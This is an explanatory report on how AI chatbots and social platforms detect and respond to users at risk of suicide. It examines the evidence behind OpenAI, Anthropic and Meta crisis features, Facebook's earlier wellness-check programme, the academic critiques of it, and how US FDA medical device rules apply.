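# Evidence standards for AI crisis interventions before deployment at population scale

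## How AI platforms detect and respond to users in crisis

An automated crisis intervention is a system that detects signs of suicide or self-harm risk in what a user writes and responds. Social media companies run these systems on posts and searches, and AI companies run them on private conversations with chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI. The response may only display a helpline number, or it may lead to police visiting the user's home.

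Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026). As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had authorised no chatbot for mental health care. Experts cited by GAO warn that some of the guardrails developers have added may not work. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic announced their crisis features as product updates in blog posts and help pages, sometimes with endorsements from clinicians and results from the companies' own tests.

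### From a message to a response

AI platforms can detect a user in crisis in two ways. The chatbot itself may be trained to recognise distress and change what it writes, or a classifier, a smaller AI model that scans the conversation as it unfolds, may raise a flag that triggers something outside the reply. Anthropic uses both methods. It trains Claude to answer with care and also runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on Claude.ai. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the helpline banner some users see there comes from the classifier, not from Claude.

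A flag means different things at different companies. According to Anthropic's published protocol, its system also flags fiction with strong themes of suicide and users who want advice on helping someone else, so a flag on Claude.ai does not necessarily mean that the user is at risk. Meta looks for conversations in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, even subtly. OpenAI sets a higher threshold, a "serious safety concern", for its most intrusive feature. Companies choose these thresholds and change them. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it had failed to block some content, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

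Risk may also become clear only over many messages. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier signs of danger that a separate model writes and ChatGPT can use in later chats. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In the company's internal tests, safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

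After detection, a person may review the case. Platforms tend to reserve review for escalation, meaning responses that involve someone outside the conversation. Review can catch mistakes before they reach a parent or friend, but it takes time and exposes a very private exchange to a stranger. It also depends on staffing. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content it has to read.

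### Changed replies and helpline banners

The least intrusive response changes only what the chatbot says to the user, and nobody else learns of the exchange. ChatGPT may decline part of a request, try to calm the conversation, and point the user to local helplines or trusted people. OpenAI says that in the most serious cases, ChatGPT directs the user to seek emergency help.

Most of the published evidence concerns this kind of response, and most of it comes from vignette tests, which grade a system's replies to written or simulated crisis conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's desired behaviour in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult suicide and self-harm conversations, up from 77% for the previous version. An automated grader produced those scores. Human clinicians who rated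 replies in the same project agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard behind the 91% is somewhat uncertain.

In Anthropic's tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer simulated conversations. Anthropic also had its models take over real conversations, shared by users through a feedback button, that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of these, against 36% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic ran all these tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives on Claude.ai, so the results reflect the underlying model better than the product.

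Outside testers have found weaker performance. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* of October 2026, the US non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers. After the launch, across several mental health conditions, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. The institute behind the test takes some funding from AI companies, including makers of products it evaluates, but says it keeps full editorial control.

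A helpline banner lets the user see that the system has detected a possible crisis. Claude's banner offers helplines chosen by location and, through the non-profit Koko, a tool for writing a safety plan, which is a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. If the user dismisses the banner, it stays hidden for about two hours. Neither Koko nor the helplines receive anything from the conversation. Anthropic says it would rather show the banner when nobody needs it than miss someone who does, which is a reasonable trade-off when a mistake takes only a moment of the user's attention.

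A banner or a suggested helpline number may do little for a person in serious danger, because it leaves them to make contact alone. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (NPR, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide after confiding in the chatbot for months. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, the US national helpline, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that someone with suicidal intent needs to be connected to a person trained in assessing that risk.

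### Alerts to a parent or chosen contact

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out in May 2026, is the most fully described example of escalation to someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. The feature becomes active only if that person accepts an invitation within a week.
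2. Automated monitoring looks for talk of self-harm that indicates a serious safety concern.
3. If it finds any, a message warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI says it strives to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message or in the app. The notice gives the general reason, asks the contact to check in and links to expert guidance. It contains no chat details or transcript.

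Either party can end the arrangement at any time. Users have a good deal of control, and the warning in step 3 gives them a chance to speak to the contact before OpenAI does. The design could also lead some users to write less openly the next time. The announcement includes no data on either effect.

It also gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell how many serious cases the monitoring misses or how many flags the reviewers reject. It does not report how many notices go out, how often the team meets its one-hour target, whether contacts check in, or whether the users concerned fare any better. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice may not always reflect what the person is experiencing, but does not say how often that happens.

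Trusted Contact also does nothing for users who have not enrolled. NPR set up a new account for *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) and saw no mention of the feature. When the reporters asked about it in voice mode, the chatbot at first suggested they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that voice mode did not yet support the feature, that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to users who type about suicidal thoughts, and that adoption was good, but gave no numbers. The experts NPR consulted saw some promise in the feature. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, said that people in her focus groups had wanted this kind of arrangement, made in advance while they were thinking clearly. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, said that people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden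 on others, and she doubted that a bot could get them past that. If she is right, enrolment will be lowest among some of the people the feature is meant to help.

In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), Meta announced that it would notify parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their teenager's chat with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. The teenager does not have to agree to the alert. A dedicated AI system identifies the chats, and staff review each one before Meta sends an alert. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta still alerts the parent. It accepts that some parents will receive alerts without real cause but has not given a figure for how many.

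OpenAI has offered alerts to parents with linked accounts since September 2025. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of the chatbot into which the company automatically places anyone it estimates to be under 18. When Common Sense Media tested the alerts, its staff explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

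OpenAI disputed the test. A spokesperson said that linking two accounts and activating the alerts can take several hours, and that most of the testing had probably begun and ended before the alerts were active (Reuters, carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 as *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026). Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. A test with about a dozen fictional teenagers cannot establish how often the alerts fail for real ones. But even if OpenAI's explanation is right, a parent who links an account during a crisis may have no working alert for hours, and this became known only after an outside test.

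### Calls to emergency services

The strongest response is for a company to ask the police or an ambulance service to make a wellness check, a visit to someone reported to be at risk. Meta already does this when it learns of a Facebook or Instagram post that suggests a credible risk of suicide, and it made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025. In July 2026 it said it was building the same ability for adults' and teenagers' conversations with Meta AI. OpenAI's September 2025 plans for teenagers also included alerting law enforcement in rare emergencies, according to Windows Report in *ChatGPT for Teens*.

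Meta's figure counts referrals but does not show how many of the people visited were in danger, what the responders did, or how those people were doing a month later. The same information is missing throughout the longer history of Facebook's programme.

Anthropic's published materials describe nothing this intrusive. The company has internal procedures for concerns that reach it by other routes, such as a report from another user, but its protocol does not detail them.

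### How many people this concerns

In the best-known estimate of scale, OpenAI calculated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also found explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. In August 2026, NPR applied the 0.15% figure to 900 million weekly users and arrived at 1.35 million people a week. Common Sense Media notes that by September 2026 OpenAI claimed over 1 billion weekly users. If the share has held steady, more than 1.5 million people now have such conversations each week.

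The weekly figure may have changed. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed. The figure is based on how OpenAI classified what people wrote, and it does not directly measure how many of them went on to attempt suicide. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a reliable yearly total, because that could count the same person many times.

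Reviewing roughly 1.5 million people a week would mean reviewing nearly 9,000 an hour, day and night. No small team could do that, so companies let software handle the mild responses alone and send only a small share of cases to human reviewers.

### The terms used to judge such a system

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags. If 100 users are at risk and the system flags 80 of them, its sensitivity is 80%, and the other 20 get no response.

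*Specificity* is the share of people not at risk whom the system correctly leaves unflagged. Even at 99% specificity, the system flags one in every hundred of these people, which could be nearly 10 million on a platform with a billion users.

The *base rate* is the share of the screened population that has the target condition, and it depends heavily on the condition. Far more people think about suicide in a given month than attempt it, so the base rate is higher for a system meant to detect suicidal thoughts than for one meant to predict attempts.

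*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are true cases. It matters to a parent who has just received an alert because it is the chance that the alert is right. It falls as the base rate falls, even if the classifier stays the same. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI uses the engineering terms "precision" for positive predictive value and "recall" for sensitivity, and it counts conversations rather than people. Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more true cases but adds more false alarms, so a company has to decide whether missed cases or false alarms are worse.

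The remaining two terms concern what happens after the flag. A *randomised trial* assigns people by chance to an intervention or a comparison, so researchers can attribute later differences to the intervention. Without chance assignment, researchers can easily misread the comparison. People who click on a helpline link probably differ from those who ignore it in how distressed they are and how willing they are to accept help, and those differences could explain what happens to them next.

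A *surrogate outcome* is something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. For example, researchers may use helpline clicks as a surrogate for prevented suicide attempts, because attempts are rare and hard to observe. But a click may not lead to a call, and a feature can increase clicks without preventing any attempts.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Any company that launches an automated crisis intervention is claiming, whether or not it says so, that the system finds the right people, that the response helps them, and that the intervention does more good than harm overall. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

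To show that its system detects the right people, a company has to compare the system's flags with an independent judgement of who was at risk, and report both the cases the system missed and the people it flagged wrongly. OpenAI's 0.15% figure cannot show that detection is accurate, because the figure was produced by detection.

Vignette tests come closest to showing that the response helps, but they show only that a reply matches what clinicians or the company wanted, not what a real person does after reading it. The case for Trusted Contact rests on research showing that social connection protects against suicide. That makes the idea plausible, but a technology company's notice to a friend is a particular kind of connection that could go well or badly.

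The claim that a system does more good than harm must account for everyone the system affects, including the people it flags by mistake. Some users may stop writing honestly once they know that software scans for certain words. False alarms will frighten some parents, and some of their children will trust them less afterwards. A system could find most of the people at risk and help many of them, yet still do more harm than good if it harmed enough other people. The harm from a mistake depends on the response. An unneeded police visit can't be undone once officers arrive, whereas a user can dismiss an unneeded banner in a second.

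## What Facebook and other early programmes left unmeasured

Automated crisis interventions ran on social media and school computers for years before companies added them to chatbots. The organisations running these programmes mostly counted alerts and referrals, so there is very little evidence from them on how often a flag is right or what happens after a police visit. None of the organisations appears to have published a comparison between the people it reached and similar people it did not reach.

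### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014 Samaritans, a British charity best known for its helpline, released a free Twitter add-on called Radar. Samaritans presented it as a second chance to notice a worrying tweet from a friend. Radar checked the tweets of the people a subscriber followed against a list of words and phrases. "I hate myself" was a typical entry, according to a case study by Responsible Data (2016). When a tweet matched, Radar emailed the subscriber a link to it and advice on offering support.

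Only subscribers had signed up for Radar, and many of the people whose tweets it scanned objected, including people with mental health problems. The BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* quoted a petition warning that stalkers and bullies could use the alerts to find their targets when they were especially low. Other users mocked the false alarms, and data protection specialists raised concerns about the monitoring. Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and closed it permanently the following March. Civil Society reported that the charity's chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, cited the privacy and data protection concerns and said the charity had deleted the associated data.

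Deleting the data was the right response to the privacy complaints, but it ended any chance of studying what Radar had done. Nobody can now find out how many alerts concerned a person in real distress, how many subscribers got in touch, or whether anyone used an alert to harass someone. The episode is good evidence that people dislike being watched by followers they did not choose, but it does not test the assumption behind OpenAI's Trusted Contact that alerting a friend helps.

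### How Facebook's system worked

Facebook began testing automated detection in the United States in March 2017, after several users had broadcast their suicides on its live video service (The Ringer, 2017). That November, Rosen (2017) announced an expansion to other countries, but not the EU, in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*. According to an account from inside the company, *Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018), Facebook first relied on reports from users, then used software to prioritise the most urgent ones, and finally had the software look for posts that nobody had reported.

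Facebook's engineers first tried a list of keywords, which failed because people use the same words in jokes and complaints, for example about homework. They turned to machine learning, which needs examples of both worrying and harmless posts. Facebook (2018) explained that the examples came from posts that friends and family had reported, together with the decisions of the company's trained reviewers. Card (2018) reports in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* that the software improved when the team compared worrying posts with posts that someone had reported but reviewers had judged harmless, rather than with everything else on Facebook. These harder cases helped the software learn finer distinctions.

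In its early form, the system handled a post in four steps:

1. One classifier scored the text of the post and another scored the comments below it. Each had learned which short runs of words appeared more often in posts that reviewers had confirmed as suicidal.
2. A second model combined these scores with other details, such as the time of day, the day of the week and the type of post. This model was a random forest, which pools the results of many decision trees.
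3. If the combined score was high enough, the post went to a human reviewer.
4. The reviewer could dismiss it, have Facebook show the user helpline numbers and other support, or pass the case on for possible contact with the emergency services.

Facebook later added neural networks, which can recognise that different words have similar meanings. Facebook trained one of them on comments left on posts that reviewers had escalated for a possible visit. Friends of people in immediate danger tended to ask where they were or whether anyone had heard from them, while friends of people in less urgent trouble offered to talk. Text accounted for 80% of the weight in the best-performing version.

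Facebook has described fairly fully how its system works, and has published more than most companies have about theirs, but the description includes no sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value. Facebook conceded that the classifier did not find every post expressing suicidal thoughts, but did not estimate how many it missed. As Halsband and Heinrichs (2022) point out in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, the company also has not published the criteria reviewers use to separate real cases from false alarms.

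The training method also limits what any such figures could have meant. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019), the law professor Mason Marks observes that Facebook had no records of actual suicides to train its software on, so the software may have learned only what users and moderators perceive as suicide risk. A classifier that agreed with the reviewers every time would have repeated all their mistakes. This limitation is less damaging than Marks suggests when the task is to recognise posts that express suicidal thoughts, because a trained reader is a reasonable judge of what a text means. But deciding whether the writer is in enough danger to justify sending the police requires predicting what will happen next, and Facebook had no systematic record of that.

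### Why 3,500 wellness checks are not evidence of effect

Facebook did publish the number of times it had called for help. In November 2017, Rosen reported more than 100 wellness checks in a month prompted by automated detection. In September 2018, Card put the total since the start at more than 1,000. Two months later, MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) reported that Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, cited 3,500 reports in the past year as a sign of how well the technology was working.

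The last two figures are hard to reconcile. Card counted checks that began with automated detection. Davis may have included cases that users reported first, or "more than 1,000" may have been an old figure. The rise from 100 a month to an average of nearly 300 is equally ambiguous. The software may have improved, but Facebook was also extending it to new countries that year, and covering more people would produce more referrals even if the software got no better.

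Even if the figure of 3,500 is exact, it doesn't show how many lives the checks saved, because that depends on how many of those people would otherwise have died. Marks cites official US estimates that 9.8 million adults seriously considered suicide in 2015 and about 1.4 million attempted it. Card gives nearly 45,000 suicide deaths a year. By a rough calculation, if the 3,500 people had been at the same risk as the average adult with serious suicidal thoughts, about 500 would have attempted suicide within a year without intervention, and about 16 would have died. The people Facebook referred were presumably in much greater danger, so the real numbers could be far higher. The count would be 3,500 in either case, and also if most of the visits had gone to people in no danger.

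Some of these people would also have got help without Facebook, because the comments that led the software to flag a post often came from friends who were already looking for them. Others may have been harmed by the visit. The count does not separate these groups.

Facebook could not separate them either. It told The New York Times that, for privacy reasons, it did not follow up on what came of its calls to the police, in a passage quoted by Techdirt's *The Internet Giant's Dilemma* (2019). Its spokeswoman Emily Cain told Marks instead that first responders usually keep the outcome confidential, though they occasionally share it, which would mean that Facebook was often unable to follow up rather than choosing not to. If so, Facebook learned only the outcomes that responders chose to report, which may well have been the successes. A sheriff's department in New York State praised the company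 in a promotional video in 2017, but a department whose officers had visited someone by mistake would have had less reason to take part.

Marks also asked whether Facebook tested the accuracy of its predictions. Cain replied that the company audited its handling of suicide and self-harm content as it did all other content, and declined to go into detail. Such an audit can show whether reviewers followed the company's rules, but not whether those rules identified people in danger.

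Meta does not appear to have released outcome data since. Facebook's *Tightening Our Policies and Expanding Resources to Prevent Suicide and Self-Harm* (2019) reports on consultations with experts and changes to content rules, and its *Creating Hope Through Action for Suicide Prevention and Awareness* (2021) announces further content limits and a toolkit for conversations about suicide challenges that spread online. Meta's current help page, *Suicide prevention*, states that wellness checks "have saved lives" but gives no number or source. Some checks quite likely have, since police officers have told reporters of people they reached in time. But the page does not show how many checks it took to save one life, or what effect the other checks had. Meta's total of more than 19,000 referrals in 2025 is about five times the earlier figure of 3,500, but it does not measure outcomes either.

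### China's Tree Hole and school monitoring software

A similar count led to a bolder claim about a Chinese programme, Tree Hole Action. The programme uses AI to search an online space called "Zou Fan Tree Hole" for messages that suggest a high risk of suicide, then arranges help for the people who wrote them. Khan and Javed's (2022) literature review, *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Strategies for Assessing Suicidal Behavior and Mental Illness*, repeats a 2021 paper's finding that the programme prevented 3,629 potential suicides.

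Taken literally, this means that 3,629 people would have died without the programme. Most people who attempt suicide survive. The US figures above show roughly one death for every 31 attempts, so even if all 3,629 people had been about to make an attempt, about 120 would be expected to die. The ratio in China may be quite different, and the programme may have reached people in exceptional danger, but it is still very unlikely that all of them would otherwise have died. The figure makes more sense as a count of people the programme rated as high-risk and tried to help. The programme may have helped a good number of them.

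The review names no comparison group for the number, yet it credits the programme with improved outcomes. Its stated criteria allowed only randomised trials and reviews, but it includes the Tree Hole paper, which it lists as a qualitative study. A reader who saw the figure in a medical journal could easily mistake it for a trial result.

In the United States, companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian sell schools software that scans what pupils write and search for on school accounts and devices and alerts staff to signs of self-harm. Gaggle has advertised yearly totals of lives saved, which have the same problem as the Tree Hole figure. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2023), a RAND report, drew on interviews with people who worked with such systems. Some described alerts that had identified an at-risk pupil whom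 nobody had noticed. But the researchers found little evidence of benefits or risks, and no comprehensive study of the effect on youth suicide prevention.

Reporters have since obtained some of the missing numbers from individual school districts. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials considered almost two-thirds of them to be nothing of concern. The alerts also covered subjects such as violence and drugs, so this figure is not a positive predictive value for suicide risk, and it does not count the pupils whom the software missed. It is still more informative than anything Facebook published, because someone local checked each alert and recorded a verdict. Facebook's reviewers made similar judgements every day, and the company could have published a summary without identifying anyone.

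### Barnett and Torous: treat it as clinical research

Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, and John Torous, a psychiatrist, were the mildest of Facebook's academic critics and wanted the programme to continue under stricter rules. Their 2019 medical journal paper, *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*, presents the programme as an example of a dilemma in digital health, where machine learning advances faster than clinical evidence. They called it innovative and commended its aim. But they argued that it should meet the ethical standards of clinical research, including review by outside experts and informed consent from users, according to CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*. Torous said the average user might not know the screening was happening.

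Several others took the same view. Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues (2021), in *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems*, wanted an ethical review before a platform collects such sensitive data. In Science Media Center's *Ethische Aspekte bei Facebooks Suizid-Prävention*, Christiane Woopen, then chair of the European Commission's ethics advisory group, said that Facebook should have to prove, with independent scientists and published data, that its screening did more good than harm. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, a suicide researcher in Vienna whose group had worked with Facebook on guidelines, welcomed the company's pioneering role in the same piece, but he too noted that any evaluation it had carried out was unpublished.

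The known facts support the demand for outside review. Before launch, an independent committee would almost certainly have asked how Facebook planned to find out what happened after a police visit. The company would then have had to arrange to get that information or explain why it could not. US rules on human research did not require Facebook to seek outside review, because they do not cover most technology companies.

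The case for requiring consent is harder to judge than the case for outside review. If Facebook had screened only users who consented, the programme might have missed many of the people it was meant to help. Nobody knows how many, because Facebook did not offer the choice. Neither requirement depends on the other. A company can submit its plans to outside reviewers without asking users for permission, so people who oppose requiring consent may still support review.

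### Marks: predict less

In *Artificial Intelligence for Suicide Prediction* (2018), Marks urged companies to publish their algorithms and the outcomes of their interventions, and suggested regulating the software as a medical device. By 2019 he had concluded, in The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More*, that the risks were high, the benefits were unclear, and Facebook should do less monitoring for suicide risk. He would allow it only in very limited circumstances, such as a live broadcast of a suicide attempt.

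Marks's gravest concern is police encounters. He describes several Americans whom officers shot dead after someone had called for help. One was John Albers, a high school student who died in January 2018 after a caller told the police that he had threatened suicide during a video chat. Another was Jason Harrison, whose mother had asked the Dallas police to take him to hospital. These cases show that a visit can kill the person it was meant to protect. But in both, a person made the call, not an algorithm, and they don't show how often a visit ends this way. No one followed up Facebook's thousands of referrals, which could have helped to answer that question.

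Marks also fears that mistaken flags will put people in hospital against their will. According to a summary by Advisory Board, The New York Times examined four police reports of visits that Facebook had prompted. In one, an officer made a woman go to hospital for an assessment although she denied having suicidal thoughts. Her denial does not prove that the flag was wrong, since people in danger often deny it, and four reports are too few to estimate a rate. Marks adds that suicide risk is higher shortly after people enter and leave psychiatric hospitals. But hospitals admit people because they are at high risk, so this pattern alone does not show that the stay made them worse.

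Marks's complaint about secrecy holds up better, but it is too broad. Facebook had explained in some technical detail how its classifiers worked. It did not disclose how well they worked, how reviewers made decisions, or what happened afterwards. Marks goes beyond the evidence when he calls the system inherently inaccurate, because proving that would require the data Facebook withheld.

Marks and the other critics disagree most sharply about the remedy. Barnett and Torous suggested following each user's risk over time with a model fitted to that person, hoping to reduce errors. Marks replied that this would require unprecedented surveillance and still rely on poor data. He added that many attempts are impulsive and come from people who showed no earlier signs for a personal model to learn from. That objection is strong, but Marks also faults Facebook for not knowing who went on to attempt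 suicide. The company could learn this only by obtaining health records or following people up, which would make the programme more intrusive. Outside researchers working with a limited sample could reduce the intrusion, and Marks had earlier proposed that Facebook share its predictions with them.

### Toomey's reply and Facebook's own defence

James Toomey, a legal scholar who once worked for a university police force, argues in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy of the Good* that Marks was wrong to compare Facebook to a doctor, because it was acting more like a worried bystander. Friends, neighbours and strangers have always called the police about people they fear for. They miss many cases and raise many false alarms, and health privacy law does not apply to them. An algorithm that finds people in danger even slightly more reliably would be an improvement,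 so Toomey considers it misguided to regulate it like medicine. He also opposes making the system opt-in, because he thinks the people who stayed out would probably be the ones most likely to be suicidal.

Toomey is right that the alternative to Facebook's system was not perfect detection. But his argument still depends on the system being better than bystanders, and he writes that he has "no idea how effective the algorithm is". The same reviewers handled reports from friends and flags from the software, so Facebook could have compared the share of each that reviewers considered serious. It has not published that comparison.

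There is also reason to doubt that the software makes up for bystanders' main weakness by catching people whose friends fail to notice or have drifted away, as Toomey hopes. According to Facebook's engineers, reports from friends and family and the comments around them were the system's strongest signal. It therefore had the least information when nobody had replied to a post. Automated flags also supplemented friends' reports, so any false alarms from the software were additional.

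Toomey calls alerting the police a civic duty. The philosophers Halsband and Heinrichs start from a standard account in medical ethics, on which a person has a duty to rescue someone only if, among other conditions, the action will probably prevent the harm. Someone who finds a stranger on the wrong side of a bridge railing can be fairly sure that stepping in will help, but a company that sends officers to a home because of a post cannot be, unless it knows how earlier visits turned out. Toomey himself would like to see data on actual suicides, but he and Marks disagree over whether Facebook should continue the programme without such data.

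Facebook defended its programme by pointing to how quickly it could offer help and to its network of friends. Davis told CNN that, according to experts, people in distress need help as fast as possible and benefit from hearing from those who care about them. Cain told The New York Times that the company had decided to err on the side of offering resources quickly. John Draper, who directed the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, praised Facebook for being ahead of other companies; his organisation had advised Facebook and received funding from it.

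The only supporting measurement Facebook offered was that reports prioritised by its software reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. This may be a real benefit, since speed matters in an emergency. But the software prioritised the most alarming reports, which reviewers would probably have handled faster anyway. Help is also not always welcome. Scientific American cited research by Megan Moreno, a specialist in adolescent medicine, and others, which found that people sometimes block friends who report their posts, making those friends less likely to report again. Erring on the side of caution is also easier to defend when showing someone a list of helplines than when considering them for a police visit, and Facebook used the same detection system for both.

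The company also maintained that it was not practising medicine. "We're not doctors," Dan Muriello, one of the engineers, said in Card's article. In September 2021 Facebook added a notice to that article and to the engineering post, stating that its algorithms are not intended to diagnose or treat any mental health condition. The purpose a company states for its product can largely decide whether it is legally a medical device, so the notice could affect the software's legal status even though it did not change what the software does.

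## Deciding whether US medical device law applies

Under US medical device law, a notice like Facebook's can affect how much evidence a company must produce. If the law applies to an automated crisis intervention, the company will usually have to submit evidence to the FDA before launch. Otherwise, no device rule requires that evidence, however many people the system reaches, though some state chatbot laws impose separate duties.

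The FDA considers each software function separately. A chatbot that drafts emails and also screens users for suicide risk could contain one function that is a device and many that are not. For the crisis function, the questions come in this order:

1. Does the maker intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or condition? If not, it is generally not a device.
2. Does it fall under an exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, chiefly the one for wellness software? If so, it is not a device either.
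3. If it is a device, does the FDA consider the risk low enough to leave the rules unenforced?

Any other device has to meet the ordinary rules, which usually include premarket review.

### Medical purpose

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), a briefing for a meeting of outside advisers, explains that this intent is objective, so the private intentions of the company's staff do not settle it. The agency can infer intent from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution.

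Suicide fits this definition awkwardly. Suicidal thoughts are often a symptom of depression, which is a disease, but suicide is an act. A company could argue that a feature meant only to keep someone safe through an immediate crisis does not treat or prevent a disease. The argument is weaker for features that detect suicide risk than for those that respond to it, because the part of the definition about diagnosis also covers "other conditions", and being at high risk of suicide could count as one.

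The briefing offers some support for a broad reading. It covers products for psychiatric conditions, "including uses that increase a patient's access to mental health professionals", which might include a link to a counsellor. But the FDA used that wording to set the scope of one meeting and stated that the document did not propose any policy. The briefing also mentions monitoring for suicidal thoughts as a safety measure within a therapy product, but does not explain how the FDA would treat the same monitoring on its own. The FDA does not appear to have ruled publicly on a crisis detector built into a general-purpose chatbot.

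### The wellness exclusion

The Cures Act excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. Companies are most likely to cite the exclusion for software that is "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing any disease or condition. A step counter or meditation timer would normally qualify.

This exclusion is of little use to a company offering a crisis intervention. A function with no medical purpose doesn't need the exclusion because device law doesn't cover it anyway. If the FDA decided that a detector of suicidal thoughts had a medical purpose, the company could not then claim that the detector was unrelated to any condition.

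Another exclusion covers some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). An alert to a parent or friend does not meet that condition.

### Low-risk devices

Enforcement discretion is weaker protection than exclusion. The FDA cannot regulate excluded software as a device. Software under enforcement discretion may still be a device, but the FDA has said it does not intend to apply the device rules to it. The agency could change that policy without a new law from Congress.

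The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the guidance it issued on 6 January, replaced a 2019 version. To benefit, a product must have only wellness uses and must also be low-risk. The FDA sets out the test as a series of questions:

- Does the maker claim only to support general health, for example by helping with stress, sleep or self-esteem, without mentioning any disease?
- If the maker does mention a disease, does it claim only that healthy habits may reduce the risk of a chronic condition or help people live well with it, and do experts generally accept that link? One of the FDA's examples is software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety.
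- If the answer to either question is yes, is the product low-risk? It must not be invasive or implanted, or use technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls.

Most crisis interventions would fail before the question about risk came up, because recognising that someone may be suicidal goes well beyond stress management and has little to do with lifestyle choices. The FDA also rules out products whose advertising, interface or functions refer to specific clinical conditions, recommend specific clinical action, or target screening or monitoring for a disease.

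Under the guidance, a wellness product may tell a user that seeing a health professional could help, provided the notice names no condition, does not call the result abnormal and is not part of ongoing monitoring to manage a disease. The FDA was writing mainly about wearable sensors whose readings fall outside a normal range. A chatbot message that mentions suicide and gives a crisis number would be hard to fit within those limits. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the new guidance does not specifically address AI products.

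Under a separate policy, the FDA does not apply its oversight to low-risk software functions for people with a diagnosis. Examples include an app that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" for coping with anxiety, and software that sends reminders or motivational messages to people recovering from addiction. The FDA reserves its oversight for device functions that could endanger a patient if they failed to work as intended. A page of coping advice is therefore likely to avoid oversight, but a suicide-risk detector is not, because its failure may leave a person in danger without help.

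The FDA's guidance states that coverage under the wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective, so a company's claim that its product is covered does not show that the product works.

### Why a disclaimer usually works

Since the wellness rules offer so little protection, a general-purpose platform has to argue that its product isn't intended for a medical purpose. This argument usually succeeds, because the easiest evidence of intent to find is the company's own statements, and a company that sells a chatbot for homework, coding and conversation has said little about treating disease. It can describe its crisis features as safety measures, much as a shopping centre might train its guards to respond to a visitor in distress.

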